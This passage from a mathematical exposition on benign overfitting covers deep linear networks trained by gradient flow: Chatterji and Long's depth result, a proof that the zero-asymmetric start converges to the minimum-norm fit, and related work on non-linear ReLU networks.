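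In infinitely many dimensions with a fixed covariance, benign overfitting needs a very particular spectrum. It does not occur with eigenvalues of 1/i², because r_j is then about j, which makes j* at least proportional to m. It does occur with eigenvalues of 1/(i ln²(i+1)), but the excess error from noise falls only like 1/ln m. Bartlett and colleagues conclude that the typical setting for benign overfitting is a finite-dimensional space with far more dimensions than examples.

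### Depth and the noise

Chatterji and Long (2023), in *Deep Linear Networks can Benignly Overfit when Shallow Ones Do*, extended this analysis to networks of any depth. Let P be the projection onto the span of the training inputs. Any exact fit W splits into WP and W_⊥ = W(I − P). Since PX = X, the matrix WP also fits the data exactly, and its rows lie in the span, so it must equal W_min. Hence

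W = W_min + W_⊥.

Depth, width and starting weights can therefore affect only W_⊥, the part that acts on directions absent from the training inputs. Chatterji and Long conclude that the variance, the part of the error that comes from fitting noise, is exactly the same for a deep linear network as for a single layer.

This holds for the noise inside W_min, but training can also carry noise into W_⊥. In the earlier two-layer example with W_1 = [1 β; 0 1], the weight b on the unseen direction ended at about 0.79β for the label 1, and would have ended at about 1.25β if noise had raised the label to 2. Chatterji and Long count this effect as additional bias and bound it separately, so their statement about noise covers its whole effect only when W_⊥ is zero.

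### The random start and the bound

Their main theorem concerns gradient flow on a network with d inputs, k outputs and hidden layers of width h. The hidden layers between the first and the last start at the identity. The first and last layers start with independent Gaussian weights, scaled so that their singular values are close to α and β respectively. (The paper's definition makes α² and β² the variances of single weights, but its proof divides these variances by h.)

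The gradient for the first layer ends in Xᵀ, so training never changes W_1(I − P). Writing W_1(0) for the first layer at the start, this gives

W_⊥ = W_L…W_2 · W_1(0)(I − P).

A small α makes the right-hand factor small, and the convergence proof limits how much the later layers can amplify it. Under the theorem's conditions, each layer stays within 1/(2L) of its initial value in spectral norm, so the norm of the product W_L…W_2 stays below a constant times β. The proof also shows that the training loss falls to zero exponentially, which the split into W_min and W_⊥ requires.

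The argument resembles the one for the zero-asymmetric start, with the roles of the first and last layers swapped. It uses only the gradient of the first layer, which stays steep because the last layer is large. The loss therefore falls at a rate proportional to β²σ_min(X)², where σ_min(X) is the smallest singular value of the data matrix. As in the proofs for identity and wide random starts, fast convergence keeps the weights close to their initial values.

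The conditions are α ≤ 1, a width of at least a constant times d + k, and

β ≥ C · max{1, √(L‖X‖₂‖Y‖_F) / σ_min(X)}.

A further condition on the width matters only when α is not small. For the data in the last row of the table, with ‖W*‖ = σ = 1 and three layers, β must be at least about 70 times the unspecified constant C. The width must be at least about a million times another unspecified constant. Chatterji and Long's network therefore needs an unusually large last layer.

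With high probability, the excess test error is then at most a constant times

(s/m)‖W*‖_F² + k log(k/δ)(j*/m + m/R_{j*}) + (s/m)‖W_⊥‖_F²,

where δ is proportional to the probability of failure. The first two terms are the known bound for W_min. From the formula for W_⊥, the last term is at most of order α²β²ks/m. (The published bound adds another term proportional to α², which this direct estimate makes unnecessary.) As α goes to zero, the bound therefore approaches the one for a single layer. For a fixed α it gets worse with depth, because β² has to grow in proportion to L.

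The convergence part of the theorem would hold equally well for random labels. The risk bound depends on assumptions about the data: the noise must have light tails, m must exceed constant multiples of r_0 and j*, and R_{j*} must be large compared with m. The spectrum also links the two parts of the theorem, because σ_min(X)² is at least of order s. The weak directions that store the noise also keep the examples linearly independent, and without that independence the loss could not reach zero.

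The theorem gives only an upper bound on the effect of W_⊥. Chatterji and Long think a deep linear network could have lower risk than W_min only if its starting weights happened to approximate the true map. Random starting weights usually approximate it poorly, so they add error.

### Simulations

Chatterji and Long trained three-layer linear networks by gradient descent on 100 examples with three outputs and noise of variance 1. Ten input directions had variance 1 and the rest had variance 0.01. Each hidden layer was ten times as wide as the input and output combined, and training continued until the loss was below 10⁻⁷. They averaged the results over 20 runs.

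When the first layer's initial weights were small, the trained network was close to W_min and had low excess error. Larger initial weights gave higher error, consistent with the bound. The same happened when they fixed the scale of the first layer and varied that of the last. Their theorem does not explain this second result because it requires a large last layer, and they do not know how to prove the result in general.

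For two layers, *Convergence and Implicit Bias of Gradient Flow on Overparametrized Linear Networks* offers a partial explanation. Gradient flow ends exactly at W_min if it reaches zero loss and the starting weights satisfy

W_2W_1(I − P) = 0 and P W_1ᵀW_1(I − P) = 0.

A last layer at zero meets the first condition. A wide random first layer nearly meets the second, because its columns are nearly orthogonal and nearly equal in length. If all weights start with variance 1/h, the distance between the trained network and W_min shrinks like 1/√h. With this variance, the network's initial output also shrinks as the width grows, which it does not do under the scaling in *Width Provably Matters in Optimization for Deep Linear Neural Networks*.

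### The fit that the zero-asymmetric start selects

Wu and colleagues proved that gradient flow from the zero-asymmetric initialization reaches zero loss when the examples are linearly independent. Their theorem does not identify which exact fit the flow reaches, but a short induction on the gradient formula does.

Suppose there are fewer examples than inputs. The claim is that at every step, each layer before the last has the form

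W_j = I + B_j, with B_j = P B_j P,

and the last layer satisfies W_L = W_LP. In words, B_j acts only within the span of the training inputs, and the rows of W_L lie in that span. At the start, every B_j and W_L are zero, so the claim holds.

Suppose it holds at some step. Then every layer before the last commutes with P, since PW_j and W_jP both equal P + B_j. The gradient for such a layer is

(W_L…W_{j+1})ᵀ (WX − Y) Xᵀ (W_{j−1}…W_1)ᵀ.

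Xᵀ = XᵀP and P commutes with the layers to its right, so P can move to the right-hand end. W_L = W_LP, so another P can move through the first bracket to the left-hand end. The gradient therefore has the form P(…)P, and the update keeps B_j within the span. The gradient for the last layer is (WX − Y)Xᵀ(W_{L−1}…W_1)ᵀ, and here too P can move to the right-hand end. The claim therefore holds at the next step.

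It follows that W = WP throughout training. If the loss reaches zero, W is an exact fit whose rows lie in the span of the training inputs, so it equals W_min. A single layer trained from zero reaches the same matrix. The result does not depend on the step sizes or the depth, although depth does change the path of training.

A bound on the training loss now also bounds the predictions. Let λ be the smallest eigenvalue of XᵀX. Since the rows of W − W_min lie in the span, multiplying by X shrinks this matrix by at most a factor of √λ. Combined with Wu and colleagues' bound ℓ(t) ≤ e^{−2λt}ℓ(0), this gives

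‖W(t) − W_min‖_F ≤ e^{−λt} ‖Y‖_F / √λ.

For the data in the last row of the table, again with ‖W*‖ = σ = 1, the distance falls below 10⁻⁶ after about 19 units of time, at any depth. From then on, the network has practically the same test error as W_min, so the results of Bartlett and colleagues apply to it. It overfits benignly on this spectrum and harmfully on data with 2,000 directions of equal variance. If training stops early, the predictions can still depend on depth.

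The argument requires that every output be observed for every training input. In the matrix-completion example with w_11 + ½w_22 = 1, one-layer and two-layer networks reached different fits from the same starting point. The single observation in that example involves both input directions, so the span is the whole space and the condition W = WP excludes no solutions.

Starting the first layer at zero leads to W_min more directly, provided that the other layers allow training to reach zero loss. The rows of W_1 then stay in the span, and so do those of W, whatever the other layers do. Gruber and Avron prove this for one hidden layer. The fit that training selects also depends on the architecture. *A Unifying View on Implicit Bias in Training Linear Neural Networks* (Yun, Krishnan and Mobahi, 2020) studies a family of linear networks that includes convolutional ones. In some of these, as in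 diagonal networks, gradient flow can select a fit other than W_min, so depth can change the prediction.

### How far this reaches into non-linear networks

Chatterji and Long also trained three-layer networks whose units replace negative values with zero, on 500 noisy examples with ten inputs. The excess error again rose with the scale of the first layer but changed little with the scale of the last layer, a difference the linear theory does not predict.

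Very wide non-linear networks in the lazy regime behave like linear regression on a fixed set of features. The proof of the theorem for W_min requires features that are a linear transformation of independent components. Bartlett and colleagues point out that the lazy-regime features do not meet this requirement, although their variances decay suitably slowly. *Sufficient Conditions for Stability of Minimum-Norm Interpolating Deep ReLU Networks* describes minimum-norm interpolation as sufficient for benign overfitting in existing analyses.

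The equal-variance rows of the table show that this is true only for suitable data. *Sufficient Conditions for Stability of Minimum-Norm Interpolating Deep ReLU Networks* (2026) leaves this condition to the analyses it reviews.

*Benign Overfitting of Two-Layer ReLU Networks in Fixed Dimension through Localized Initialization* (Park, Blöbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2025) gives the closest non-linear counterpart. It proves that gradient flow on two-layer networks of finite width converges to an exact fit, and that the excess error vanishes as the number of examples grows. The proof requires bounded labels and inputs distributed uniformly on a sphere of fixed dimension. As in the linear case, one part of the trained network approximates ridge regression while another stores the remaining noise, here in narrow spikes around the training points.

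The spikes come from a special initialisation, in which most hidden units each respond only to inputs in a tiny region around a random centre. These regions shrink as the number of examples grows, and training time grows roughly as m³. The proof also relies on the lazy regime. It therefore shows that gradient flow can produce benign overfitting in a non-linear network, but not that it does so from ordinary starting weights.

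Without such spikes, a preference for smooth fits can harm generalisation. Karhadkar, Sietsema and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces*, measure smoothness by a norm that combines a function's size with that of its derivatives. For a range of such norms and inputs of fixed dimension, they prove that if an exact fit has a norm within a constant factor of the minimum, its excess error does not fall to zero as noisy examples are added. A smooth function that fits a noisy training point is also wrong in a neighbourhood around it, and these neighbourhoods together cover a fixed share of the input space. The theorem applies to a trained network only if training selects one of these fits. Karhadkar and colleagues note that nearly all proofs of benign overfitting in neural networks need many more input dimensions than examples.

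Experiments on non-linear networks more often find tempered overfitting, in which fitting the noise raises test error by a moderate amount that does not vanish with more data. *Deep lifts* (2026) proves a bound of this kind for networks drawn at random from those that fit the training data closely. If an adversary corrupts a small share of the labels, the bound levels off at roughly that share times the network's width, up to logarithmic factors. For wide networks, this upper bound can be too large to be informative, and the actual error may be much lower.
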